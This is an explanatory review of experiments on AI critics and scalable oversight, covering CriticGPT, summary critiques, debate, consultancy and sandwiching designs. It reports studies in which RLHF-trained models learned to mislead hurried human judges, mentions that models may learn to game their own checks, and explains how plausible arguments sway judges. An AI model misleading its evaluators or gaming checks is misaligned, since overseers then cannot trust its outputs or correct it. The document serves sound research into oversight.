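# Experiments with AI critics: do machine critiques help people and AI models judge model outputs?

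## What is an AI critic, and what is it supposed to improve?

An AI critic is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, a comment pointing out errors in the answer. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then reads the answer and the critique and decides whether to accept or reject the answer. A critique may also help someone repair the answer, but its purpose here is to improve the judge's decision. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained critics for text summaries, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained one for program code. Critics are now used in ordinary software work too. By October 2025, OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, according to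 Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

Those verdicts matter because developers train language models on them, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read a model's answers and rate or rank them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings, since paying people to read every answer would cost too much. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The method relies on people usually being able to judge an answer faster and more easily than they can write an ideal one. Human verdicts also serve as tests. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type in a question and pick the better of two models' answers.

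Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person in a hurry approves of it, and how highly the reward model scores it. Training directly optimizes the reward model's score, which inherits the weaknesses of hurried approval. Their subjects had three minutes to judge an answer about a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and ten minutes to judge a program. Even before the model had any RLHF, they misjudged 41 to 43% of the answers about stories (random guessing would give 50%) and 31% of the programs.

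The same study also reports that, in one setting, people approved wrong answers 65% of the time after RLHF, up from 41%, although the model had hardly become more correct. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this result. The training code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in roughly 86 to 88% of cases, and the reward model was not given the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one setting and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. How much ordinary training leads models to mislead people remains an open question, and the effect sizes in Wen and colleagues are a poor guide.

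More time does not solve the problem when the material is technical. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and took around fifty minutes per example, yet they missed many bugs that other contractors had inserted. McAleese and colleagues blame short reviews first, then gaps in knowledge (of a particular software library, for instance), then the difficulty of some bugs. The amount of material to check adds to the problem. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that, if AI systems become productive enough at mathematics, they will produce proofs faster than anyone can verify them. People also respond to features that have little to do with correctness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters favour longer answers and answers that agree with what the user already believes.

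Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger model. Critics are one such method, and another is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers.

### What goes in and what comes out

In an example from McAleese and colleagues, the task is to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside one permitted directory. The answer's code checks whether the file's path begins with the directory's name. The critic quotes that check and comments that a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another place) would get past it, as would a second directory whose name starts with the same letters. A full critique is a list of such quoted passages with comments. The standard version of this critic, which OpenAI named CriticGPT, writes four comments on average. The judge can check each comment against the quoted line, then judge the answer.

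Saunders and colleagues trained their models on several neighbouring tasks, and the differences in input and output keep the terms apart.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | question | answer |
| Verdict | question, answer | flawed or not flawed |
| Critique | question, answer | a comment naming a flaw |
| Checking a critique | question, answer, critique | whether the critique is valid and helpful |

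A score is a graded verdict on an answer. Saunders and colleagues computed one by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "yes, this answer has flaws" and "no". A score of 0.88 means that an answer is probably flawed but gives the judge nothing specific to check, whereas a critique names something the judge can check. But a critique is not itself a verdict. In this experiment, the critic had to write one even when the answer was perfect, so the existence of a critique was not evidence of a flaw.

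In self-critique, one model writes both the answer and the critique. Saunders and colleagues chose this so that the critic could find any mistake the answering model "knew about." OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator likewise share one underlying model. But a model may fail to understand the same things when reviewing as when writing, while a critic from a different model family might have different gaps. The model may also learn to game its own checks, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs of this. Self-correction differs in that a model uses a critique to revise its own answer, with the aim of improving the answer rather than helping a judge.

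### Why checking could be easier than finding

A critic can make an answer easier to check by pointing to its flaw, as one of the test tasks in Saunders and colleagues shows. The task is a puzzle that lists many clauses, each of the form "g is false, or f is true, or a is true", and asks for values that satisfy them all. Someone checking a proposed solution has to go through the list until a clause fails. If a critic names the failing clause, the judge only has to look up three values. Bugs in code are also often hard to find but quick to confirm once someone points to the line.

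Saunders and colleagues extend the idea with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. The analogy treats the human judge as a computer with limited time and the model as one without limits. If people must demonstrate every solution, training covers only problems they can solve, but if they only have to recognise a good solution, it covers the larger class called NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With a critic, the judge only has to recognise a valid objection, and an answer passes if no critic can produce an objection that the judge would accept. This extends training to problems one level beyond NP. The analogy assumes that the critic finds every objection and the judge never misreads one, which isn't true of real critics and judges.

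There is some practical evidence that reviewing takes a model less compute than writing. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer different amounts of compute and tested it on issues that people had already confirmed. It found a large share of the severe issues with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used. As compute was reduced, its performance dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code, which is unfavorable for oversight. The result also covers only the effort the critic needs to find a flaw, whereas the argument for critics depends on how much effort the judge then needs to confirm it.

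It also depends on the judge being able to tell true critiques from false ones. Otherwise, the judge is trusting the critic instead of the answer. A critic can report a hallucinated flaw, a problem that does not exist, as confidently as a real one, and refuting it may take longer than confirming a true comment. McAleese and colleagues warn that contractors may struggle to validate a critique that makes obscure claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which examined the errors of AI judges, concludes that a judge should treat a critic's objections as evidence to check and not as one more unsupported claim.

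A critic has to be able to explain what is wrong with an answer. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models detected flawed answers with how well they explained the flaws, and found no clear trend of the gap narrowing as models grew. They take this to mean that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques.

### Recall, precision and verdict accuracy

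Suppose a critic reviews 100 answers, of which 60 are sound and 40 have one flaw each. The critic reports at most one problem per answer. It flags 30 of the flawed answers, naming the flaw correctly each time, and also flags 12 of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound answers | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic finds, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 30 of 42, or 71%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the critic flags, here 12 of 60, or 20%. Verdict accuracy is the share of answers that the judge correctly accepts or rejects. A judge who rejects exactly the answers the critic flags makes 30 correct rejections and 48 correct acceptances, for an accuracy of 78%. Following the critic this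 way would help a judge who otherwise accepted every answer and was right 60% of the time, but it would hurt a careful reader who was already right 85% of the time.

Precision depends on how common flaws are. If the same critic reviews 1,000 answers and only 100 are flawed, then at the same rates it finds 75 flaws and raises 180 false alarms. Its precision drops to 29%. A judge who rejects every flagged answer and accepts the rest is right 79.5% of the time, compared with 90% for a judge who accepts every answer.

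Verdict accuracy can also hide a change in how readily a judge accepts answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges that work with both images and text, adding plausible explanations to the answers being judged. Average accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, from 58.3% to between 56.4 and 56.7%, but the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. The judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, and the additional right answers they accepted offset most of the loss in accuracy. These explanations supported the answers, while critiques argue against them, so a critique could in principle make a judge reject more answers, both right and wrong.

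Recall and precision pull against each other. McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a critique makes, the likelier it is to catch a given bug, and the likelier it is to contain hallucinated flaws or nitpicks, complaints that are true but trivial. Where the balance should lie depends on who reads the output. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to appear only when its expected benefit exceeds its cost, and they write the net value as

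P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If precision is 71%, as in the example, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and each false alarm wastes another fifteen, then a comment about a bug that would have wasted an hour saves about 29 minutes on average. A comment about a slip that would have wasted five minutes loses about 11 minutes on average, even though it is just as likely to be true. For automatic checks during training, where no person has to read each comment, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms in return for higher recall.

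### A correct critique and a better verdict

Experiments on critics ask two questions. Is the critique correct? And does it make the judge more accurate?

An accurate critique can still lead a judge to the wrong verdict. Suppose a tenant asks a model whether her lease allows her to leave at sixty days' notice, and the model correctly replies that it does, but misspells the landlord's name. The critic quotes the misspelling and points it out. The judge is short of time and would otherwise have accepted the answer, but takes the mistake as a sign of careless work and rejects it. The critic's precision on this item is still perfect, because everything it said was true.

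Some researchers build this difference into their ratings. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) scores a critique's correctness separately from its strength, so a critique that only nitpicks can earn full marks for correctness and still be weak. Noticing an error is also different from changing one's verdict. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors but revised their own ratings at similar rates whether the AI output was right (17%) or wrong (21%).

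*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) reports the starkest case, though its critic only predicts whether an AI agent will fail at a task and doesn't write comments. Given one failing and one successful run, the critic rated the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When its warnings interrupted the agents, one agent's success rate on a set of multi-step questions fell from 64% to 38%. On a simulated household task where agents nearly always failed without the critic, another agent's success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points.

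Their explanation is a piece of bookkeeping that carries over to judges. Let p be the share of verdicts that a judge gets wrong alone, r the share of those that critiques put right, and d the share of right verdicts that critiques spoil. The change in accuracy is then

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only when p is greater than d / (r + d). Say critiques repair 30% of a judge's wrong verdicts and spoil 10% of the right ones. A judge who errs on 20 answers in 100 gains 6 and loses 8, and ends up worse off. A judge who errs on 40 gains 12 and loses 6, provided that the two rates stay the same for the weaker judge, who may also be worse at spotting a false critique.

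## How do researchers test whether critiques help?

To find out whether critiques correct more mistaken verdicts than they cause, researchers need answers they know to be right or wrong, a judge who isn't told which are which, a baseline to compare the assisted judge with, and a measure of success. Each of these choices affects what a good result means.

### Where the errors come from

Saunders and colleagues asked people to look for flaws in summaries that models or other people had written in the ordinary way. Flaws that a model makes without being asked to are natural errors, the kind a critic would be used to find in practice. Because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in such a summary, the experimenters can count how many flaws a reader finds with and without a critic, but they cannot calculate recall, the share of all the flaws that the reader finds.

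Researchers can test critiques on errors that someone has already found and described. McAleese and colleagues collected programming answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. The bugs are natural, but the selection favours bugs that are easier to find, because it excludes any that the original rater missed.

They also paid contractors to insert bugs, and these were harder to spot and more severe on average. Contractors were asked to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although this rule was not strict. Because the bugs were picked partly for being hard for critics, a critic's recall on them may differ from its recall on everyday code. Edited code might also look edited, which would let a judge spot the change without understanding the bug. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered programs from untouched ones and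 found that small models did poorly, while larger ones did better.

Saunders and colleagues also had people write deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw each writer intended. These summaries imitate the output of a model that has learned to win approval for wrong answers, though people may not mislead in the same ways such a model would. Some datasets mix several kinds of error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) combines mistakes that models made on deliberately difficult questions with flaws that experts wrote, or that models wrote on request and experts reviewed.

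### Where the truth comes from

Researchers want to use critics and debate on questions that nobody can otherwise settle, but to measure whether these methods work, they need questions with answers that someone can verify. Irving and Askell described this problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) and proposed starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not.

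The easiest way to establish which answers are correct is to use questions that come with an answer key. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, drawn largely from practice exams, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long stories. A key makes scoring easy, but it only shows which option is right, not where an argument for another option goes wrong. Keys can also be faulty. Early trials revealed recurring formatting errors in MMLU, and its maintainers fixed the most systematic ones before the experiment.

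Expert annotation can supply the missing detail. For FindTheFlaws, experts marked where a long solution went wrong, or described the error, in subjects including medicine, law and mathematics. The work is slow, and the experts considered only 222 of 319 medical solutions unambiguous enough to use.

For some tasks, a program can determine the correct answer. Saunders and colleagues, for example, included the task of adding two six-digit numbers. A short hand-written program can compute the sum and identify which digit of a proposed answer is wrong, so it can check critiques as well as answers. For ordinary code, experimenters can run the program on test cases, but this only reveals bugs that affect those cases. The file-opening function described earlier would pass every test that did not include a symbolic link or a similarly named directory. McAleese and colleagues let their reviewers run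 the code, but used a written description of each bug as the reference. Raters who could see this description agreed with each other more about which critiques were good.

Researchers can also ask questions whose answers are in a text that the judge cannot see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where only the advising models could read the articles. The advisers quoted passages, and a tool confirmed that each quotation came from the article. A judge needs some evidence of this kind because, as Irving and Askell note, nobody can usefully judge an argument about a coin flip that only the two debaters saw. They also require that the false answer be plausible, since otherwise the honest side wins however poor the judge is.

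### Making the judge weaker than the model

Hiding the article from the judge creates an artificial gap between judge and model. When Kenton and colleagues gave the judges the full article and no adviser, every judge, even the weakest, did better than with any form of AI advice. Such experiments test whether a judge can work from selected evidence, but they are a weaker test of whether it can follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

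A time limit has a similar effect on people. The QuALITY stories are about 5,000 words long and normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes per question, so their participants had to rely on a model to find the relevant passages.

Other experiments choose judges who lack expertise. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers had about twenty minutes to research each question online. The researchers wrote new questions or modified existing ones to keep the freelancers from finding the answers by searching for the questions.

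A smaller model can also replace the human judge, which makes large experiments affordable. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the adviser and weaker models such as GPT-3.5 as judges, on 128 questions from each of nine tasks. How much weaker the judge is than the adviser matters. Their weakest judge, Gemma 7B, seemed unable to use a debate at all. If the judge is the same model as the advisers, the experiment doesn't test whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one unless some text is hidden from the judge. It also remains uncertain how well a weak model stands in for a person.

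### Sandwiching

Sandwiching places a model between people who know less than it does and people who know more. Bowman and colleagues took the idea from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra and illustrated it with medical advice. A large language model was trained on more medical writing than any clinician has read, including a great deal that is wrong. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from it, for instance by asking the same question in many ways and keeping only consistent, well-supported answers. They are not allowed to consult clinicians or medical textbooks. Once they are satisfied, clinicians grade the result. If it falls short, the researchers change the method and try again.

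The experts take part only at the end because the non-experts stand in for people supervising a future model that no expert can check. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, without the experts' corrections.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their experiment. They used an answer key instead of experts, and participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People supervising a model on questions with no known answer would not get this feedback.

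The design fails if the supposed non-experts are too good at the task. In each of two groups of five, one participant outscored the model without any help, and Bowman and colleagues removed both from the results. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to detect cases where assistance doesn't help.

Irving and Askell had earlier suggested using people in place of the AI as well. Two experts would argue before a layperson about a question with an agreed answer in their field, and one of them would lie. The experts really do know more than the layperson, but they may be poor liars, since most have only practised telling the truth. The honest side could then win for a reason that would not apply to an AI.

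### What to compare the assisted judge with

A judge who is right 75% of the time with a critic's help may have gained a lot from the critic or nothing. Experimenters collect verdicts under different conditions, called comparison arms, to help tell these cases apart.

| Arm | What happens | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge sees the question and answer without advice | The judge would have done as well unaided |
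| AI alone | A model gives the verdict | The AI would have done as well without the judge |
| Judge with critique | The judge reads a critique and decides | (the method on trial) |
| Simple deference | Experimenters score an imaginary judge who always follows the AI | Trusting the AI would have done as well as checking it |
| Consultancy | An AI argues for a randomly assigned answer, and the judge may question it | The judge believes whatever the AI argues |
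| Open consultancy | An AI argues for the answer it has chosen | Hearing the AI's own case would have done as well |

Like some other recent papers, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats consultancy as a model of everyday use, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. In experiments, however, the consultant usually argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. They wanted to simulate a bad case of RLHF, in which human feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This method also produces equal numbers of cases with right and wrong advice, which makes it easier to measure how judges respond to each.

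But random assignment makes deference look bad. Let a be the share of cases in which the judge follows a consultant who is right, and b the share in which the judge follows one who is wrong. In consultancy, the judge's accuracy is

(a + 1 − b) / 2.

A judge who always follows the consultant has a = b = 1 and scores exactly 50%, however much the model knows. In open consultancy, if the model picks the right answer with probability q, the accuracy is

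q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b),

and the same judge scores q. In Kenton and colleagues, q was 88% for questions about a hidden article, 84% for text questions without one, and 71% for questions with images.

A judge who follows right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time would score 55% in consultancy. In open consultancy with q at 84%, the same judge would score 79%, which is worse than the 84% from always agreeing with the consultant. This calculation assumes that the judge follows right and wrong advice at the same rates in both arms. But Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse when an open consultant chose the wrong answer than when a consultant was assigned it, probably because models choose wrongly on harder questions.

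*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* lists several experiments in which judges were less accurate with a consultant who was wrong half the time than with two debaters. Some of debate's advantage may arise because consultancy penalizes judges for trusting their adviser, while a judge who hears both sides has no single adviser to follow. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. Stronger consultants can weaken the baseline further. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the study with freelancers, cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

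The name "open consultancy" also refers to more than one set-up. The researcher Fabien Roger introduced it in 2024. For their version, Kenton and colleagues reused existing conversations in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues used Kenton and colleagues' definition in their study with freelancers, and note that Roger's original version would be harder to beat.

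A judge with AI help can outscore both the judge alone and the AI alone without checking any of the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues describe a strategy of answering when you know the answer and deferring to the AI when you don't. Suppose someone knows 40 answers on a 100-question test with four options per question and guesses the rest. They score 55 on average. A model that is right on 60% of the questions, including 60% of those the person doesn't know, scores 60. With this strategy, the two together score 40 + 36 = 76, although the person never caught a mistake by the model on an unfamiliar question. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the pair scores 97, so its lead over the model alone shrinks from 16 points to 2.

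### What to measure

Experimenters can ask raters which of several critiques they prefer. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors four critiques of the same code, without saying who or what had written them, and had them rate each on scales from 1 to 7. They converted the resulting preferences into Elo scores, a rating system familiar from chess. The chance that a rater prefers critique A to critique B is

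1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the scores of the two writers. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. Preferences are easy to collect, but style influences them. Contractors also tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

When the code has a known bug, raters can instead say whether the critique mentions it. This measures something like recall for one chosen flaw. It doesn't count false alarms, so McAleese and colleagues separately asked raters about hallucinated flaws and nitpicks. Neither measure involves a judge's verdict on the code.

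Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of judges' verdicts separately for cases where the adviser was right and cases where it was wrong. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so they scored well when the consultant was right and badly when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy mostly reflected how often the consultant was right.

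A judge can also reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. In FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues therefore score both whether a model correctly calls a solution sound or flawed and whether the error it names matches the one an expert found. One part of the dataset consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors, and these would get full marks if only the verdict were scored. Checking the named error is a stricter test, but it can introduce other mistakes because a language model decides whether the two descriptions match.

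Confidence can change even when the verdict does not, so some experiments measure both. Bowman and colleagues had participants state their confidence on a five-point scale and compared it with how often they were right. If answers given with 80% confidence are right only 65% of the time, the participants are overconfident by 15 percentage points. The freelancers in *Confirmation Bias* instead gave a probability for each option before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and after doing their own research. Researchers can then separate the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of checking it. They can also see which individual verdicts the AI corrected or made wrong, which they could not see by comparing separate groups.

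The time that judging takes also matters. A critic that halves the time is useful even if accuracy stays the same. But if a critic raises accuracy and doubles the time, the judge might have done just as well with the extra minutes and no critic. Setting the same time limit in every arm removes this ambiguity, but then the experimenters can't see whether the critic saves time.

### A small experiment on AI-written code

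Suppose a model has written 100 short Python functions. Fifty are correct, and the other 50 each contain a bug that the model wasn't asked to add. Two experienced programmers, who take no further part in the experiment, confirm the bugs with tests and describe each one in writing. Reviewers have twenty minutes to accept or reject each function. The experimenters randomly assign the reviewers to the three arms that involve people.

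- **Reviewer alone.** The reviewer sees the task and the code.
- **Critic alone.** The critic calls each function sound or flawed and gives its reasons. No person takes part.
- **Reviewer with critic.** The reviewer also reads the critic's verdict and reasons.
- **Reviewer with assigned critic.** The critic argues for a verdict that the experimenters have assigned, which is wrong for a random half of the functions.

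Reviewers in the last two arms are told only that the critic can be wrong. If reviewers alone are right on 65% of the functions and the critic alone is right on 75%, the other two arms could produce several different results.

| Outcome | Reviewer with critic | Reviewer with assigned critic |
|---|---|---|
| Critic helps, and the reviewer adds something | 83% | 70% |
| Reviewer adds nothing, but does not simply defer | 75% | 62% |
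| Reviewer merely defers | 75% | 50% |

In all three rows, reviewers do better with the critic than without it, which would show that the critic helps. In the first row, they also do better than the critic alone. They overrule it on 11 of the 25 functions it gets wrong and on only 3 of the 75 it gets right, for a net gain of 8.

The second and third rows look identical if the experimenters leave out the assigned critic. In the second row, reviewers overrule the critic 18 times, 9 times rightly and 9 times wrongly, so their effort changes individual verdicts but not the total. In the third, they never overrule it, and their accuracy falls to 50% as soon as the critic's verdicts are no better than chance. (The figures assume that reviewers treat the assigned critic as they treat the ordinary one. Real reviewers may find a critic less convincing when it has to argue for a verdict that it would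 not have chosen.)

Reviewers who reject a function should also mark the line they think is faulty. If they reject 42 of the 50 buggy functions but mark the real bug in only 25, they made 17 of their correct rejections for the wrong reason or for no reason.

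## Do AI critiques help people find errors they would have missed?

In two OpenAI experiments, one on summaries (Saunders et al., 2022) and one on program code (McAleese et al., 2024), people who worked with an AI critic reported more real flaws than people who worked alone. Both teams also tried to measure whether critiques help people pick the better of two answers, and neither found a clear benefit. More recently, researchers have studied how programmers respond to automatic code reviewers in everyday work, where nobody knows what the programmers would have found on their own.

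### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues worked with topic-based summaries, in which a model reads a passage, such as a short story or news article, and summarises what it says about one topic. In one example, the narrator describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and finally calls him "Minecraft Steve". When asked about the setting, the model answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

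The team collected more than 15,000 critiques of such summaries from paid labellers and trained the critic, a language model, to imitate them.

In the main experiment, each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one. A labeller wrote another honestly, then a third that was meant to mislead and had a flaw that was hard to spot. Six other labellers each reviewed one summary, so each summary had two reviewers, only one of whom saw critiques from the model. Reviewers listed as many different flaws as they could, with no time limit, and read only as much of the passage as they needed. Those with critiques saw up to eight, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each would be. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there.

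Reviewers who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws, with increases for all three kinds of summary. Most of the flaws they listed came from the model, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they copied. Reports of minor flaws and omissions increased most, but reports of serious flaws and inaccuracies also increased. Reviewers who saw critiques took slightly longer, apparently because they had more to write. In an earlier trial, reviewers listed 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four critiques, and 1.31 with eight, and spent about six minutes in each case.

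People shown eight critiques might produce longer lists simply because they accept bad ones. The misleading summaries make it possible to check this, because their writers had recorded the flaw they intended. The writers looked for that flaw in the reviewers' lists and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
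| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques of other flaws, per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so reviewers were not just copying whatever the model offered. The percentages in the top row each have a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference between them is about two and a half times its own standard error. That is decent evidence, though from a fairly small experiment. The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, so the clearest gain is on flaws that people had hidden on purpose.

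### From more flaws to better judgements

Reviewers also rated each summary from 1 to 7. For summaries written by the model, reviewers without critiques found at least one flaw in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6. Reviewers with critiques found at least one in 78% of cases and gave an average rating of 4.9. So the critiques affected people's overall judgement. But nobody knew the right ratings, and a critic that produced only nitpicks might also have lowered the ratings people gave.

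Saunders and colleagues had begun with a more direct test, in which labellers chose the better of two summaries. The team took the combined opinion of five unassisted labellers as the right answer. Labellers who saw critiques written by people chose significantly more accurately. The model's critiques sped up the comparisons, but the improvement in accuracy was small and could have been due to chance. The team dropped this design because detecting any effect took far more labour. The result for human critiques suggests that good enough critiques can improve verdicts, but the model's were not yet that good. In a separate comparison, labellers judged them helpful much less often than critiques written by people.

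*AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI alignment research) by a former colleague of the team, discusses this weak result. Its author thinks the clearest test would measure how much critiques improve the speed and accuracy of people's ratings, as judged by others who have read the text carefully. The effects were so small that a clear answer would have taken a huge amount of human time. The post calls the paper probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting, but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach works for alignment in practice. It calls the misleading summaries the cleanest evidence, but notes that the experiment did not control for time very well.

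The effect may have been small partly because the task was easy. Labellers needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary without help, which left little for a critic to add. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this and also warn that a positive result on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones. The easy task could therefore have made critics look either less useful or more reliable than they would be on harder material.

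### Larger models and the flaws they leave out

Saunders and colleagues had five models of different ability each criticise their own summaries. The more capable models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Labellers found nothing wrong with more than 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with less than 15% of the weakest model's. But when a summary did have a flaw, the better models were more likely to write a helpful critique of it. The pattern was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition, and the team saw no strong reason to expect it to hold in general.

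The team measured the gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it by having the model write two summaries, then choosing between them in two ways. The first method took the summary that the model scored as less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person rated how valid and severe the critiques were, and the team took the summary with the milder critique. If the model's scores lead to better choices than its critiques do, the scores must reflect information that the critiques leave out.

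For summaries, the scores led to better choices than the critiques, by about the same margin for weak and strong models. The critiques did better for addition and for a set of reading-comprehension questions. In those tasks, a program checked whether each critique was correct but didn't check the scores, so the model could guess at a flaw in a critique and benefit only if the guess was right.

A model's score for a summary can draw on clues unrelated to any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a model might recognise a labeller's writing style and lower the score because that person's summaries tend to be flawed. The gap for summaries therefore doesn't have to mean that the model left out a flaw it could have named.

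McAleese and colleagues later found many cases of the opposite, in which critics caught bugs that a detection model missed. In the 10% of cases where their largest model for detecting altered code was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A detection model's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a critic can find.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

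CriticGPT, the critic for code, is a model from the GPT-4 family. It was trained on people's ratings of critiques, whereas the earlier critic for summaries was trained to imitate critiques that people wrote.

Most of the training data was ChatGPT's code with bugs inserted by contractors. If an existing critic found a bug too easily, the contractors made it harder to spot. For example, one function was supposed to return n empty lists. The original code created n separate lists, but the edited version used `[[]] * n`, which repeats a single list n times, so changing one changes them all.

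Next, the contractor rated four critiques of the edited code in the blind comparison described earlier. Three came from models and one came from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor judged whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it included nitpicks or fake problems, whether it missed any severe problem, and how concise it was. The contractor also rated each critique's overall quality relative to the other three.

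The team trained a reward model on the overall ratings and optimised the critic against it, as in ordinary RLHF. The inserted bugs seem to have been important, because critics trained only on ratings of unedited code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for, which made the reward model worse. They roughly extrapolate that ChatGPT, without the critic training, would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many inserted bugs as the critic did.

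The final step is a search, which takes place each time CriticGPT reviews an answer. The search program makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the code and generates four different continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic quote another passage at the end of each, and again generates four continuations of both. After four rounds, there are 28 candidate critiques. The program picks the one with the highest value of

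reward-model score + bonus × number of highlighted passages.

A larger bonus favors longer critiques. Suppose one candidate comments on two passages and has a reward-model score of 1.0, while another comments on four passages and scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the long one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Its two extra comments may point out a bug that the short critique missed, which would improve recall. But its reward-model score may be lower because one of those comments looked false or petty. A larger bonus therefore also lets through more hallucinated flaws and nitpicks.

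The search can remove only the false comments that the reward model scores low. The reward model was trained on contractors' ratings, so a false claim that would have convinced the contractors could remain even with a small bonus.

McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus sizes, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlighted passages. They do not know which size best helps people rate answers. Collecting a separate set of ratings and training a separate model for each size was too expensive.

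### Contractors, CriticGPT and the two together

McAleese and colleagues then compared CriticGPT's critiques with critiques by contractors from OpenAI's regular pool. On natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique in 63% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The standard error is a little over 2 points, so the preference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors, who spent about fifty minutes on each example. The team accepts that some programmers could surely have outperformed CriticGPT.

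CriticGPT's lead over people was smaller on natural errors partly because people could find these more easily. CriticGPT was also trained mostly on inserted bugs. Before the team added the search, it had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among those bugs, and its critiques of natural errors could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's. The 63% figure is therefore a better guide to everyday code than the result for inserted bugs, although it measures which critique raters preferred, not how many errors each critique found.

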